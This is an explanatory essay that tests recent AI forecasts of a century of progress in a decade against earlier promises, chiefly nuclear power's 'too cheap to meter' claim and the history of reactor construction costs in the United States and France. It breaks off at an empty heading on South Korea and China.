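# Past promises of decades of progress in a few years: nuclear power, cancer research, genomics, nanotechnology and early AI

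## What a promise of compressed progress is and how to check one

A compressed-progress promise is a claim that a technology will deliver, within a stated short time, progress that would otherwise take decades. Since 1945, scientists, officials and companies have made such promises about nuclear power, supersonic airliners, cancer treatment, the sequencing of the human genome, nanotechnology (building materials and machines at the scale of molecules) and artificial intelligence. Some of what they promised came on time, some came decades late, and some worked but cost too much for most people to use. Since 2024, prominent people in AI have predicted a century of progress in about ten years, and one way to judge such a forecast is to see how earlier ones turned out.

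### The claims made for AI in 2024 and 2025

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, a former biologist who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI could bring "the next 50-100 years of biological progress in 5-10 years". The five to ten years start when what he calls powerful AI arrives. He describes this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He thought it could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

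Amodei estimates that biology produces about one major discovery a year, usually a tool for measuring or altering living things, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in the field. The same few people often make several of them, often years after they first became possible. He infers that a shortage of talent limits discovery and that a great deal more talent could raise the rate tenfold. He is "very skeptical" of a hundred years of progress in one year, because cells and animals take time to grow and some experiments have to wait for the results of others. He expects advances that include reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease and a human lifespan of about 150 years, but warns that his list will almost certainly prove wrong in its details.

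Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, appeared on the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025. CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary* reported that he believed the end of disease could be within reach in the next decade. He said that designing a single drug takes ten years and billions of dollars on average, and that AI might cut the time to months or even weeks. The website Fanatical Futurist (2025) quoted his answer about ending disease as "Maybe within the next decade or so".

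The broadest of these claims dates from March 2025. Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), called it "likely that advanced AI will drive a hundred years' worth of technological development" in under a decade. They gave the phrase "century in a decade" a numerical meaning, using a model from growth economics:

g = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, A is its present level, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ, which they put at 0.75, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The exponent β, which they put at 2.4, allows for ideas getting harder to find as technology advances. If the number of researchers grows 4 per cent a year, roughly its pace over the past century, technology's growth settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. Technology is measured by total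 factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Growth of 1.25 per cent a year multiplies it by about 3.5 over a century, so a century of progress in a decade means the same rise in ten years.

For that to happen, research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over the decade, nearly doubling every year. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more growth. They think AI systems are likely to collectively match human researchers within two decades. In their conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold a year from that point, which produces over three hundred years of progress in the model.

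Research also needs laboratories, equipment and patients, none of which multiplies as fast as software. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this objection and test it in a footnote, credited to Phil Trammell, using a harsher formula in which additional researchers gradually run out of useful things to do in parallel. Under that formula, a ten-million-fold increase in effort gives growth of 19.6 per cent a year, while they think a tenfold speed-up requires 15 per cent. They concede that the margin is small enough that the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find. Their main reply is that a century of progress is an average over all fields. Their claim could therefore come true even if medicine stood still and Amodei were wrong about biology, given enough progress in mathematics, computer science and simulation.

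### Capability, cost, deployment and outcome

Whether a promise came true depends a good deal on which part of it one checks. Four questions need separate answers: whether the technology works (capability), at what price it works (cost), how widely people use it (deployment), and whether the promised benefit followed (outcome). Each also has to be judged as of the promised date.

In an invented example, a company announces in 2000 a filter that turns seawater into drinking water, and promises fifty years of progress in water supply by 2010: water at 50 cents a cubic metre, plants in five hundred coastal cities, and no more rationing in any of them. In 2009 the filter passes every test of purity and flow. But the water costs two dollars a cubic metre, so only six cities buy a plant, and in 2010 almost as many people live with rationing as before. The company built the filter it announced but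 broke its promise on cost, deployment and outcome.

In that story the high price explains the low sales, but deployment can also fail for other reasons. Amodei lists nuclear power and supersonic flight among technologies that work well but have had much less effect because of regulation or misplaced fear. He thinks medicine is different because doctors and patients generally use a drug once it exists, even though developing it is slow and cumbersome. If he is right, his forecast depends mostly on capability and on how long clinical trials take.

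Hassabis's remarks mix two of the four. Designing a drug in weeks is a capability, and the end of disease is an outcome. A newly designed drug still has to pass trials and be affordable, and doctors and health systems have to adopt it, so the design claim could come true in full and leave most patients no better off for years.

Checking outcomes also requires a baseline, since nobody can observe how long "progress that would otherwise take decades" would really have taken. The usual substitute is to extend the old trend. For cancer, Amodei puts the fall in death rates at about 2 per cent a year. Fifty years at that pace would cut the death rate by 64 per cent, and a hundred years would cut it by 87 per cent. To fit the same fall into five or ten years, the death rate would have to drop by about 18 per cent every year, and national statistics would show a change of that size almost at once.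 Amodei also says that cuts of 95 per cent or more in cancer deaths and new cases seem possible. At 2 per cent a year, a 95 per cent fall in the death rate would take nearly 150 years, which is longer than the 50 to 100 years he expects to be compressed.

### Reference classes and base rates

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to a new case to use in predicting its outcome. The base rate is the share of those cases that had a given outcome. In an invented example, if 8 of 40 past promises of cheap energy had come true on time, the base rate would be 20 per cent. A forecaster who knew nothing else about the forty-first promise should start near that figure and adjust it as evidence about that promise came in.

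Neither forecast starts from a base rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue from a model of research effort, and Amodei argues from the nature of biological discovery. Amodei does mention one possible reference class, the mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who have moved into biology over the past thirty years. He writes that they have had considerable success, but not the transformative effect that people had hoped for. He sets this precedent aside because he imagines an AI that would do a biologist's whole job, including designing and running experiments, while sceptics picture a tool for analysing data.

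Much of the argument over AI forecasts is about which class of past technologies to compare AI with. Some sceptics group it with virtual reality, the metaverse and NFTs (digital collectibles), which attracted great excitement and then fell short. *Beyond the AI hype*, a 2025 briefing from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), lists features that those technologies lacked: AI does cognitive work, helps to develop its own successors, adapts to many tasks and reaches users over existing networks. These differences are real, but every new technology differs from earlier ones, and a difference matters only if it removes whatever held the earlier ones back. Delivering AI over the internet avoids the rewiring of buildings that electricity required, but it doesn't shorten a trial in which doctors must wait three years to see which patients survive. The sceptics' list is also flawed, because choosing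 only technologies that fell short settles the answer in advance.

The sample is also small, with perhaps a dozen large, famous, well-documented promises since 1945. If 2 out of 10 such promises had succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the underlying success rate would run from about 3 to 56 per cent, even on the generous assumption that the ten were a random sample.

### How collections of old predictions mislead

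The promises that later writers quote are never a random sample. Writers quote failed predictions for decades because they are amusing, but rarely think to quote fulfilled ones, which have become ordinary facts. This can greatly distort an estimate of how often promises come true. If forty of a hundred promises came true, and later writers quote half of the sixty failures but only one in ten of the successes, a reader finds thirty failures and four successes and concludes that about 12 per cent of promises come true, when the real figure is 40. Companies that advertise their past triumphs bias the sample the other way. The remedy for both biases is to select promises by their original wording, before knowing how they turned out, and to search as hard for kept promises as for broken ones.

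Quotations also lose their qualifiers when repeated, sometimes within days. On *60 Minutes*, Hassabis said that with AI's help "one day maybe we can cure all disease", as VentureBeat quoted him. Business Today's headline, *AI could eradicate all disease in just 10 years* (2025), omits "maybe". *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, September 2026) reports Amodei's prediction that AI could help cure most diseases in five to ten years, but its headline omits "help".

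People who make promises sometimes drop the conditions themselves, as journalists do. Anthropic began marketing its shares on 10 November 2026, ahead of its stock-market listing. In its video for investors, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past", and that he thought this would take less than a decade. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* compared this with the 2024 essay, which had narrower aims. In the essay, some rare cancers might persist, Alzheimer's would be preventable though existing damage might be hard to undo, heart disease would get better treatment, and the timetable would start only once powerful AI existed. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Germany's former health minister Karl Lauterbach called cures for cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years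 impossible. He was responding to the video, so a reader could agree with him and still find the essay plausible.

Some promises are too vague to check. In June, the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quoted Hassabis as saying that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-level abilities across the board, could have "10 times the impact of the Industrial Revolution" and have it ten times faster. Impact has no agreed unit and the claim has no starting date, so no future event could show him to be wrong. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a far smaller claim that anyone can check. Isomorphic Labs, the Google spin-off where Hassabis works on drug discovery, had cancer drugs in preclinical trials and hoped to begin clinical trials by the end of the year.

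Conditions attached in good faith can also make a forecast harder to score. If powerful AI arrived in 2030, the forecast in Amodei's essay would come due between 2035 and 2040, but it could never fail if powerful AI never arrived. The statement to investors is cruder and easier to test, because its ten years end in November 2036 whatever happens to AI. Someone would still have to decide how rare a disease must be to count as a relic.

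### Learning rates

Many of the old promises were about price, and for price there is a standard measure. The learning rate is the percentage by which unit cost falls each time cumulative production doubles, counting every unit that anyone has ever made. It comes from a simple formula:

cost of the nth unit = cost of the first unit × n^(−b)

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

Doubling n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), whether the step is from 1 unit to 2 or from 5,000 to 10,000, so one percentage can describe the whole curve. With a learning rate of 20 per cent, b is about 0.32 and each doubling leaves 80 per cent of the previous cost. Ten doublings leave 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, of the initial cost.

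The formula does not include time. Ten doublings mean 1,024 times the initial number of units, which makers of a small mass-produced part may reach in a few years but builders of power stations may never reach. Each doubling also takes more units than the one before. An industry that has already built a hundred plants must build three hundred more to double its total twice, and at a 20 per cent learning rate this lowers the cost by only 36 per cent. A promise that costs will fall quickly therefore depends on fast growth in production as well as a high learning rate.

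A learning rate measures how much cost falls with each doubling of cumulative output, but people often quote falls in price per year as if they were the same thing. CFG, for example, cites a statement by Dane Vahey of OpenAI that the price of AI models fell 99 per cent in eighteen months, a drop that took solar power almost forty years. Those figures compare speeds and don't show how much was produced along the way. At a learning rate of 20 per cent, a 99 per cent fall in cost takes about 21 doublings, or more than a million times the initial cumulative output.

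The formula describes a pattern in past costs but doesn't show that experience caused it, because wages, materials, safety rules and design changes also affect costs. These factors can make costs rise overall, and then b and the learning rate are negative. At a learning rate of minus 10 per cent, ten doublings multiply unit cost by about 2.6.

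## Nuclear power, 1945 to 1973, what was promised and how much was built

Nuclear power stations get their heat from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms such as uranium. The heat makes steam, which drives a generator, much as in a coal-fired station. The US Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, gave it a monopoly over nuclear materials and assigned it to develop both weapons and civilian power. An experimental reactor in Idaho produced the first nuclear electricity in December 1951. The country still had no commercial nuclear power station when the AEC's chairman made the best-known promise about the technology less than three years later.

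### What Lewis Strauss predicted

In September 1954 that chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a meeting of science writers that their children would probably have electricity at home "too cheap to meter". He added that the children would know great famines only from history, travel quickly and with little danger by sea and air, and live far longer, as disease yielded and scientists learned why people age. Just before this he listed "unlimited power" among the results of "15 short years", by which he probably meant the years since the discovery of fission, not a deadline.

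"Too cheap to meter" meant that electricity would cost so little that measuring each household's use would not be worth the trouble. Customers could pay a flat fee, as many New Yorkers then did for water. Strauss made the comparison with water himself a few days later on the radio programme *Meet the Press*, when reporters asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for reactors. He said the day might be "close at hand" and that he hoped to live to see it.

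He had told the science writers that a serious government body should not make predictions, but that "as a person, I suffer from no such inhibition". The promise was therefore his own and not AEC policy. But he headed the agency and repeated the prediction on national radio, so he could hardly expect the public to make that distinction.

The speech also contained a more modest forecast that came true, about when nuclear power would be available rather than what it would cost. Strauss quoted Lawrence Hafstad, who ran the AEC's reactor development, as saying that industrial atomic power was 5 to 15 years away, depending on how hard the country worked at it. The Shippingport station in Pennsylvania reached full power in December 1957, and by 1961 two plants built by industry, in Illinois and Massachusetts, were also operating.

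### Whether he meant fission or fusion

Some defenders of the industry argue that Strauss was talking about fusion, the joining of light atoms that powers the sun. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, made the fullest case in 1980, relying on Strauss's son, former AEC staff and a biographer. The AEC's fusion programme was still secret in 1954, so Strauss could not have mentioned it, and the Forum concluded that he had deliberately left the power source unnamed. It also said he expected his vision to come true only for much later generations, which is hard to reconcile with his hope of living to see it.

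Thomas Wellock, a government historian, found no evidence in Strauss's papers that he had meant fusion, as he reports in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*. The speech dealt with fission throughout, and the staff suggested topics such as Shippingport and the new Atomic Energy Act. In one surviving staff memo, *National Association of Science Writers Address*, Allardice (1954) proposed that Strauss discuss radioactive fall-out and did not mention fusion power, though an omission from a single memo is weak evidence.

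Strauss's later remarks are better evidence of what he meant, which was almost certainly fission. He said "close at hand" in answer to a question about reactors. In August 1955, once he could discuss fusion in public, he called it a "very long range" prospect and stressed the word "very", so he is unlikely to have thought it close at hand eleven months earlier. William Laurence, a *New York Times* science reporter who heard the speech, also took it to be about fission.

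### Why cheap fuel did not mean cheap electricity

The complete fission of a kilogram of uranium-235 releases as much heat as burning nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal. If fuel was the main expense of making electricity, a fuel this concentrated ought to make it very cheap. In 1994 the government economists Gielecki and Hewlett recalled in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States* that people had expected an energy revolution in which fuel's share of generating cost would fall almost to zero. Laurence predicted that within a decade nuclear fuel would be so cheap that only hydroelectric power, which needs no fuel, could compete.

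Utilities replied that fuel was a small part of the bill. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called "too cheap to meter" a myth for this reason. The trade journal *Electrical World* called the idea a "delusion" that would make it harder for companies to explain their charges.

According to Makhijani (2004), in *Atomic Myths, Radioactive Realities*, even if fuel had been free, households and small businesses would still have paid 85 per cent of the cost of their electricity, and the largest industrial users 60 per cent. Makhijani is a critic of nuclear power, but on this point he agrees with the power companies of the 1950s.

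On those figures, a household paying $10 a month spends $1.50 on fuel. If the fuel became free and nothing else changed, the bill would fall to $8.50. But a reactor costs more than a coal-fired boiler. If $2.50 of the original bill went towards building the coal station, and a nuclear station cost 60 per cent more, that part of the bill would rise to $4 and the household would pay $10 again.

The calculation can also start from the nuclear station's own costs. If capital, meaning construction and the interest on it, makes up 60 to 70 per cent of the cost of generating nuclear electricity, generation would be only 30 to 40 per cent cheaper even if fuel, staff and repairs were free. If generation is half of a household's bill, and wires and administration are the other half, the bill would fall by 15 to 20 per cent.

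High fixed costs are an argument for abolishing the meter, since an extra unit of electricity costs the utility little once it has built the station. But customers' bills could easily be as large without a meter, because the flat fee would still have to pay for the station and the wires, and customers with no reason to economise would soon need more of both.

### More sober estimates

Engineers and officials who had studied the costs expected much less than Strauss did. C. G. Suits, General Electric's director of research, said in 1951 that atomic power was "expensive power, not cheap power". A few months before Strauss's speech, the AEC told Congress only that it hoped to lower costs to about the level of conventional power stations. A review by Makhijani's Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER, 1999) found that official studies of the 1940s and 1950s were pessimistic about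 the economics, unlike many official speeches.

*United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, a Department of Energy history (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986), reports that none of the AEC's main reactor projects in late 1953 promised significant civilian power within ten years. Some people questioned building a full-scale plant at Shippingport when it had no chance of producing power at an economic cost.

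Strauss himself opposed a crash programme. The N.Z. Press Association's *Development of Atom Power* reported him as saying in June 1956 that the United States was "not engaged in a kilowatt race" with the Soviet Union. But he was resisting a bill for government-built reactors and disliked public ownership of power, so the remark may be weak evidence of his view of the technology.

James Ramey, later an AEC commissioner, said that nobody had taken Strauss's prediction very seriously. The AEC's forecasts of how many reactors the country would build are a fairer test of official judgment, because they included quantities and dates and came from the agency's own staff.

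### How the forecasts rose

By 1962 the AEC thought that reactors were close to competing with coal and oil, and it estimated that the United States would have 40 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1980. (A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large reactor.) At the end of 1967 the magazine Resources listed the estimates for 1980 made since then: 60 to 90 gigawatts in 1964, 80 to 110 in 1966, and 120 to 170 in May 1967, with 150 the most likely figure. The forecast had nearly quadrupled in five years.

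The AEC was responding to a surge in orders. In December 1963 the utility Jersey Central announced it would buy a 515-megawatt plant at Oyster Creek from General Electric. General Electric agreed to build the whole plant at a fixed price, adjustable only for inflation, so that the utility had only to turn the key. Utilities soon bought eight more of these "turnkey" plants without government subsidy. Holl and colleagues count 75 orders for nuclear plants within four years of the Oyster Creek announcement.

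These prices were a poor guide to costs. The historian Daniel Pope explains in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* that General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold the turnkey plants to create a market and did not expect to profit from them. General Electric had already stopped offering them when it admitted in early 1967 that its earlier commitments were hurting its earnings. The Tennessee Valley Authority had judged reactors clearly cheaper than coal when it chose them, but a year later, by June 1967, it called the comparison "about a standoff".

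Utilities kept ordering reactors, including larger ones than anyone had tried. In 1967 they were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while the two newest demonstration plants produced 450 and 575 megawatts. From 1965 to 1973 they ordered an average of 23 reactors a year, or about 207 in all.

The Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (December 1972) forecast between 825 and 1,500 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, according to Gielecki and Hewlett. The country had just under 15 gigawatts at the time. Utilities would have had to add about 29 gigawatts a year for 28 years to reach the lower figure, and finish a large reactor every week to reach the upper one. In 1972 and 1973 they added between five and six gigawatts a year.

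### How much capacity utilities built

The forecasts for 1980 were the first that could be checked. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Energy Center Site Survey-1975* (1976) counted 55 reactors licensed to operate in November 1975, with a capacity of 38 gigawatts. By 1980 there were 71, so capacity had passed 40 gigawatts. It cannot have been far above 64 gigawatts, the maximum that the congressional auditors at the GAO calculated in 1979 for the early 1980s if only plants more than three-quarters complete received new licences. The AEC's 1962 estimate was therefore somewhat low, but five more years of information, most of it about orders, led to a worse forecast in 1967, when the bottom of the AEC's range was about twice what utilities achieved.

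The forecast for 2000 was off by much more. Gielecki and Hewlett put American nuclear capacity at 99 gigawatts in May 1994, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences puts it at 98 gigawatts in 2000. The Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which took over the AEC's research work, lowered the forecast somewhat in 1975, and by 1979 the official forecast was far smaller.

| Date of forecast | Source of forecast | Capacity in 2000 (gigawatts) | Multiple of the actual 98 |
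|---|---|---|---|
| December 1972 | AEC | 825 to 1,500 | 8 to 15 |
| 1974 | AEC | 850 to 1,400 | 9 to 14 |
| March 1975 | ERDA | 625 to 1,250 | 6 to 13 |
| 1979 | GAO, from orders and government expectations before the Three Mile Island accident | 340 | 3.5 |

The reactors worked, and in 1993 the 109 American reactors supplied 21 per cent of the country's electricity. This was a large contribution, but President Nixon had said in 1973 that the share would be half by 2000.

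### Slower demand and cancelled orders

American electricity production had doubled about every ten years since the start of the century, growing by roughly 7 per cent a year. Planners assumed that this would continue, but Pope puts the growth of demand in the 1970s at about 4 per cent a year, down from over 7. Growth slowed abruptly after the Arab oil embargo. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's survey, peak summer demand rose by almost 9 per cent between 1972 and 1973, and by less than 1 per cent between 1973 and 1974. Generating capacity still grew by 6 per cent in the second year, because utilities had ordered the plants long before.

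A reactor took eight years or more to plan and build, so a small error in the forecast growth rate led to a large error in orders. For example, a utility with 10 gigawatts of capacity in 1973 that expected demand to grow by 7 per cent a year would want 17.2 gigawatts by 1981 and order 7.2. If demand grew by 4 per cent a year, it would need only 13.7, and nearly half of the order would be surplus.

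Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, demand growing at 7 per cent a year would have multiplied 6.2 times, compared with 2.9 times at 4 per cent and 2.2 times at 3 per cent, which allows for a further slowdown. If utilities kept their old stations, slower growth cut the new capacity they needed to between a third and a quarter of the expected amount. Reducing the 1972 forecast in the same proportion leaves roughly 200 to 500 gigawatts, still two to five times what the country had in 2000. Slower demand growth explains much of the error, but utilities also turned away from reactors for some of the capacity they needed. Rising construction costs were one reason, and Gielecki and Hewlett also mention unresolved waste disposal, complex regulation and local opposition to new sites.

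Energy forecasters in general made the same mistake about demand. A set of models from the early 1970s greatly overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The scenarios that came closest on nuclear capacity assumed a break with the trend. In a Ford Foundation study from the mid-1970s, projected nuclear capacity in 2000 ranged from about 49 gigawatts, if energy use stopped growing, to 818 gigawatts, if past growth continued and the country relied heavily on reactors.

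Utilities dealt with the surplus by cancelling orders. A 1968 plan for the Pacific Northwest called for 20 large power stations by 1990, most of them nuclear. A group of public utilities started five reactors, finished one, and in 1983 defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds. Federal regulators granted 23 construction permits in 1974 and two in 1979, so the decline was well under way before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By 1994 nobody had completed a reactor ordered after 1973. In 1979 the GAO calculated that finishing every plant that already had a construction permit would give the country 152 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, about 50% more than it had in 2000.

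## Reactor costs, 1966 to 2026, and why experience did not make them cheap

Rising construction costs were one reason utilities cancelled so many reactors. In 1986 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the statistical agency of the US Department of Energy, compared estimated and final costs for 75 nuclear plants begun between 1966 and 1977. It used overnight cost, which is what a plant would cost if it were built instantly, with no interest on borrowed money. The figures are in 1982 dollars, so inflation does not explain the gaps between estimated and final costs.

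### Estimated and final costs of 75 American plants

Gielecki and Hewlett reprinted the EIA's averages in 1994.

| Construction began | Plants | First estimate ($ per kilowatt) | Estimate at 90 per cent completion | Final cost | Final cost as a multiple of first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | 298 | 583 | 623 | 2.1 |
| 1968–69 | 26 | 361 | 877 | 1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | 404 | 1,105 | 1,407 | 3.5 |
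| 1972–73 | 7 | 594 | 1,773 | 1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | 615 | 2,160 | 2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | 794 | 1,937 | 2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities raised their estimates over the years, but too slowly. For plants begun in 1974 and 1975, they first expected to pay $615 a kilowatt. That was almost exactly what plants begun eight years earlier had cost, so it allowed for no further increases. When the 1974 and 1975 plants were half finished, the estimate had reached $1,132, still less than half the final cost. Across the whole sample, final costs were about 14 per cent above even the estimates utilities made when plants were 90 per cent complete.

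Estimates lagged partly because reliable figures took years to appear. Montgomery and Quirk, two economists at the California Institute of Technology, described in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978) how the early turnkey plants had misled buyers. Oyster Creek's owner reported a cost of $91 million, but a later AEC study estimated that the plant had cost $170 million to build. The same study implies that General Electric and Westinghouse lost over $1 billion on all 13 turnkey plants, on sales of $1.25 billion, though Montgomery and Quirk call these numbers "at best, educated guesses".

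Utilities reported the price they had paid, so judging by the plants finished in 1970 and 1971, reactors seemed to cost about $125 a kilowatt in the money of the time. Plants finished in 1975 averaged $425 and those finished in 1976 averaged $560, but by then the boom in orders was over. Licensing and building a reactor took five years for plants completed in 1967 and nine for those completed in 1976, so a utility choosing between coal and nuclear power in 1970 had almost no completed large reactors bought on ordinary terms to learn from.

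### Whether costs fell with experience

Planners still expect reactors to get cheaper as more are built. Those following one international guideline assume that cost falls 6 per cent with each doubling of capacity once 8 gigawatts of a design exist, and other published learning rates run from 1 to 10 per cent. Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, calculated a learning rate of minus 115 per cent for 107 American plants, meaning that cost per kilowatt rose 2.15-fold with each doubling of the country's cumulative capacity.

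An average over many designs could hide savings within each one, so Eash-Gates and colleagues looked separately at the four standard American designs that had passed 8 gigawatts. Costs rose in all four, and the first plant was the cheapest in three and among the cheapest in the fourth. This is strong evidence against the guideline but weaker evidence against standardisation, because the standard designs covered only the reactor. Most American plants were custom-built around it, so builders never really repeated the same job.

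Koomey and Hultman (2007) studied 99 American reactors in *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005*. Busbar cost is the full cost of electricity as it leaves the station, including construction, interest, fuel and staff. They argued that anyone whose forecast is far from the historical median should explain why, and that some forecasts for the next generation of reactors were suspiciously low. This argument from base rates held up well at the next American plant to be finished.

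France is a better test of standardisation. A single state utility, Électricité de France (EDF), built 58 reactors of one basic type under stable rules, which came to supply nearly 80 per cent of the country's electricity. Yet *An Assessment of the Costs of the French Nuclear PWR Program 1970-2000* (Grubler, 2009) estimated that cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first generation of reactors and the last. Average construction time rose from 63 months to 126. *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (Grubler, 2010) calls this "negative learning by doing".

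Grubler had to infer the cost of each reactor from EDF's yearly investment reports. In 2012 the French national auditor published construction costs for the whole fleet, and *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (Escobar Rangel and Lévêque, 2012) compared them with Grubler's estimates. His estimates were close for the early reactors but too high for the late ones. Costs had grown by 3.76 per cent a year on the auditor's figures, which doubles them in about 19 years, and by 8.97 per cent on Grubler's, which doubles them in about 8.

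Escobar Rangel and Lévêque also found that costs fell with experience of the same type of reactor, but not with experience of the whole programme. The evidence is thin. The auditor gave costs for pairs of reactors, which leaves only 29 data points, and size, construction time and total experience rose together. An ordinary regression could not separate their effects, so the finding depends on a statistical method that combines overlapping variables.

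*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), is the widest survey. It covers the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries, 58 per cent of all those ever built. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much more slowly in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded that there is "no inherent cost escalation trend" in nuclear technology.

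Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, objected to almost every part of this. Some of the early American reactors in the survey produced only tens of megawatts, so a fall in cost among them is weak evidence about plants of 1,000 megawatts. South Korea was the only country where costs declined in the modern era, and its figures came from its own nuclear utility without an independent audit. The French auditor had left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs. Lovering and colleagues had also not released their data. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* now offers the data for download, which resolves that last objection but not the lack of an audit. The French omission lowers the reported total, but it would change the trend only if the missing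 costs fell mainly on later reactors.

Their main objection was that overnight cost excludes interest, and therefore the effect of delay. According to Eash-Gates and colleagues, interest made up about 35 per cent of the total cost of plants begun in the mid-1960s and 65 per cent for those begun a decade later. On those shares, the EIA's overnight cost of $623 for the earlier plants becomes a total of about $960, and its $2,346 for the later ones becomes about $6,700. The total rose about sevenfold between the two groups, while overnight cost rose less than fourfold.

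Overnight cost is a good measure of whether builders got better at building reactors, because it does not change with interest rates. A utility deciding whether to order a reactor needs the total cost, including interest. On whether builders improved, Lovering and colleagues have the better case, since cost trends that differ so much between countries can't follow from the physics of fission. But their survey gives little reason to expect costs to fall. Outside South Korea, most countries managed at best a slower rise in costs after 1970.

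### What made construction more expensive

Between 1976 and 1987 the Department of Energy kept detailed accounts for a Westinghouse plant whose reactor design stayed the same. Eash-Gates and colleagues split the plant's rising cost into 61 categories and found that indirect costs accounted for 72 per cent of the increase. Indirect costs cover support such as engineering offices, site supervisors and temporary buildings, but not materials, equipment or the labour of installing them.

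Work on site also slowed. Eash-Gates and colleagues examined the containment building, the airtight shell of steel and concrete around the reactor. By the end of the same 11 years, workers were installing 40 per cent less steel and 50 per cent less concrete per hour. Interviews with workers at the time suggested that they were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked tools or materials or crews from different trades got in each other's way.

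After 1987, a new design accounted for more of the cost increase. Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor relies on natural air flow for emergency cooling, so operators have less to do in an accident. To let the air through, engineers had to separate the steel shell from the concrete around it. Each layer then had to stand by itself, and the steel became five times as thick. Prefabricated wall sections, which were supposed to speed up the work, did not offset the added cost.

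Gielecki and Hewlett report that larger plants cost less per kilowatt, other things being equal, but took so much longer to build that the extra construction costs more than cancelled the saving. EDF got the same result when it moved from 900-megawatt reactors to 1,300 and then 1,500.

### Safety rules and Three Mile Island

The nuclear industry usually blames regulation, especially regulation after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. The policy analyst Roger Pielke makes this case in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*, using the survey by Lovering and colleagues. Reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. Regulators often applied new requirements to plants that were already half built, and crews had to tear out finished work.

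That comparison probably overstates the effect of the accident. Among plants begun in the same year, those still unfinished in 1979 were more likely to have been in trouble already, so they would have cost more than average anyway. Rules had also been changing for years. The number of regulators' guides to acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978, according to a count Pielke cites. A 1971 court ruling on the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland required the AEC to review the full environmental impact of every reactor it licensed.

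Costs had already risen sharply when Montgomery and Quirk wrote, before the accident. From 1972 to 1976 the cost per kilowatt of newly finished reactors rose by 136 per cent. General construction prices and interest rates alone would have raised it by perhaps 60 per cent. Montgomery and Quirk blamed shortages of labour, equipment and licensing staff for most of the increases before 1970, and new safety and environmental requirements for most of those after it. Opponents caused delays by contesting licences, but the average wait for a construction permit also grew for uncontested applications, from about 9 months for those filed in 1966 to 28 months for those filed in 1970, of which there were only three. Utilities also caused some of the delay. *Electrical World* estimated that 36 per cent of reactors under construction had their schedules set back in 1974, mostly because utilities no longer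 needed the power so soon.

It is hard to say how much of the total was due to safety rules. Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 per cent of the increase in the containment building's cost from 1976 to 2017 to safety checks interfering with work on site. They attribute roughly another 30 per cent to changes in design and engineering practice, and the rest to poor management, low morale and similar problems. But the split depends on their judgement of why crews slowed down, and the building accounts for only 3 or 4 per cent of a plant's direct costs. Many of the design changes were also meant to improve safety, so 30 per cent is best read as a minimum.

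Changing regulation cannot fully explain why reactors became more expensive. France had stable rules, one buyer and one builder, and its costs still rose, though by much less than in the United States. Changing rules may well be the main reason American costs grew so much faster, but the French increase more likely came from larger and more complicated designs and from assembling each reactor on its site over many years. Koomey and colleagues contrast this with solar panels, which factories make in huge numbers and which have become much cheaper.

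### South Korea and China

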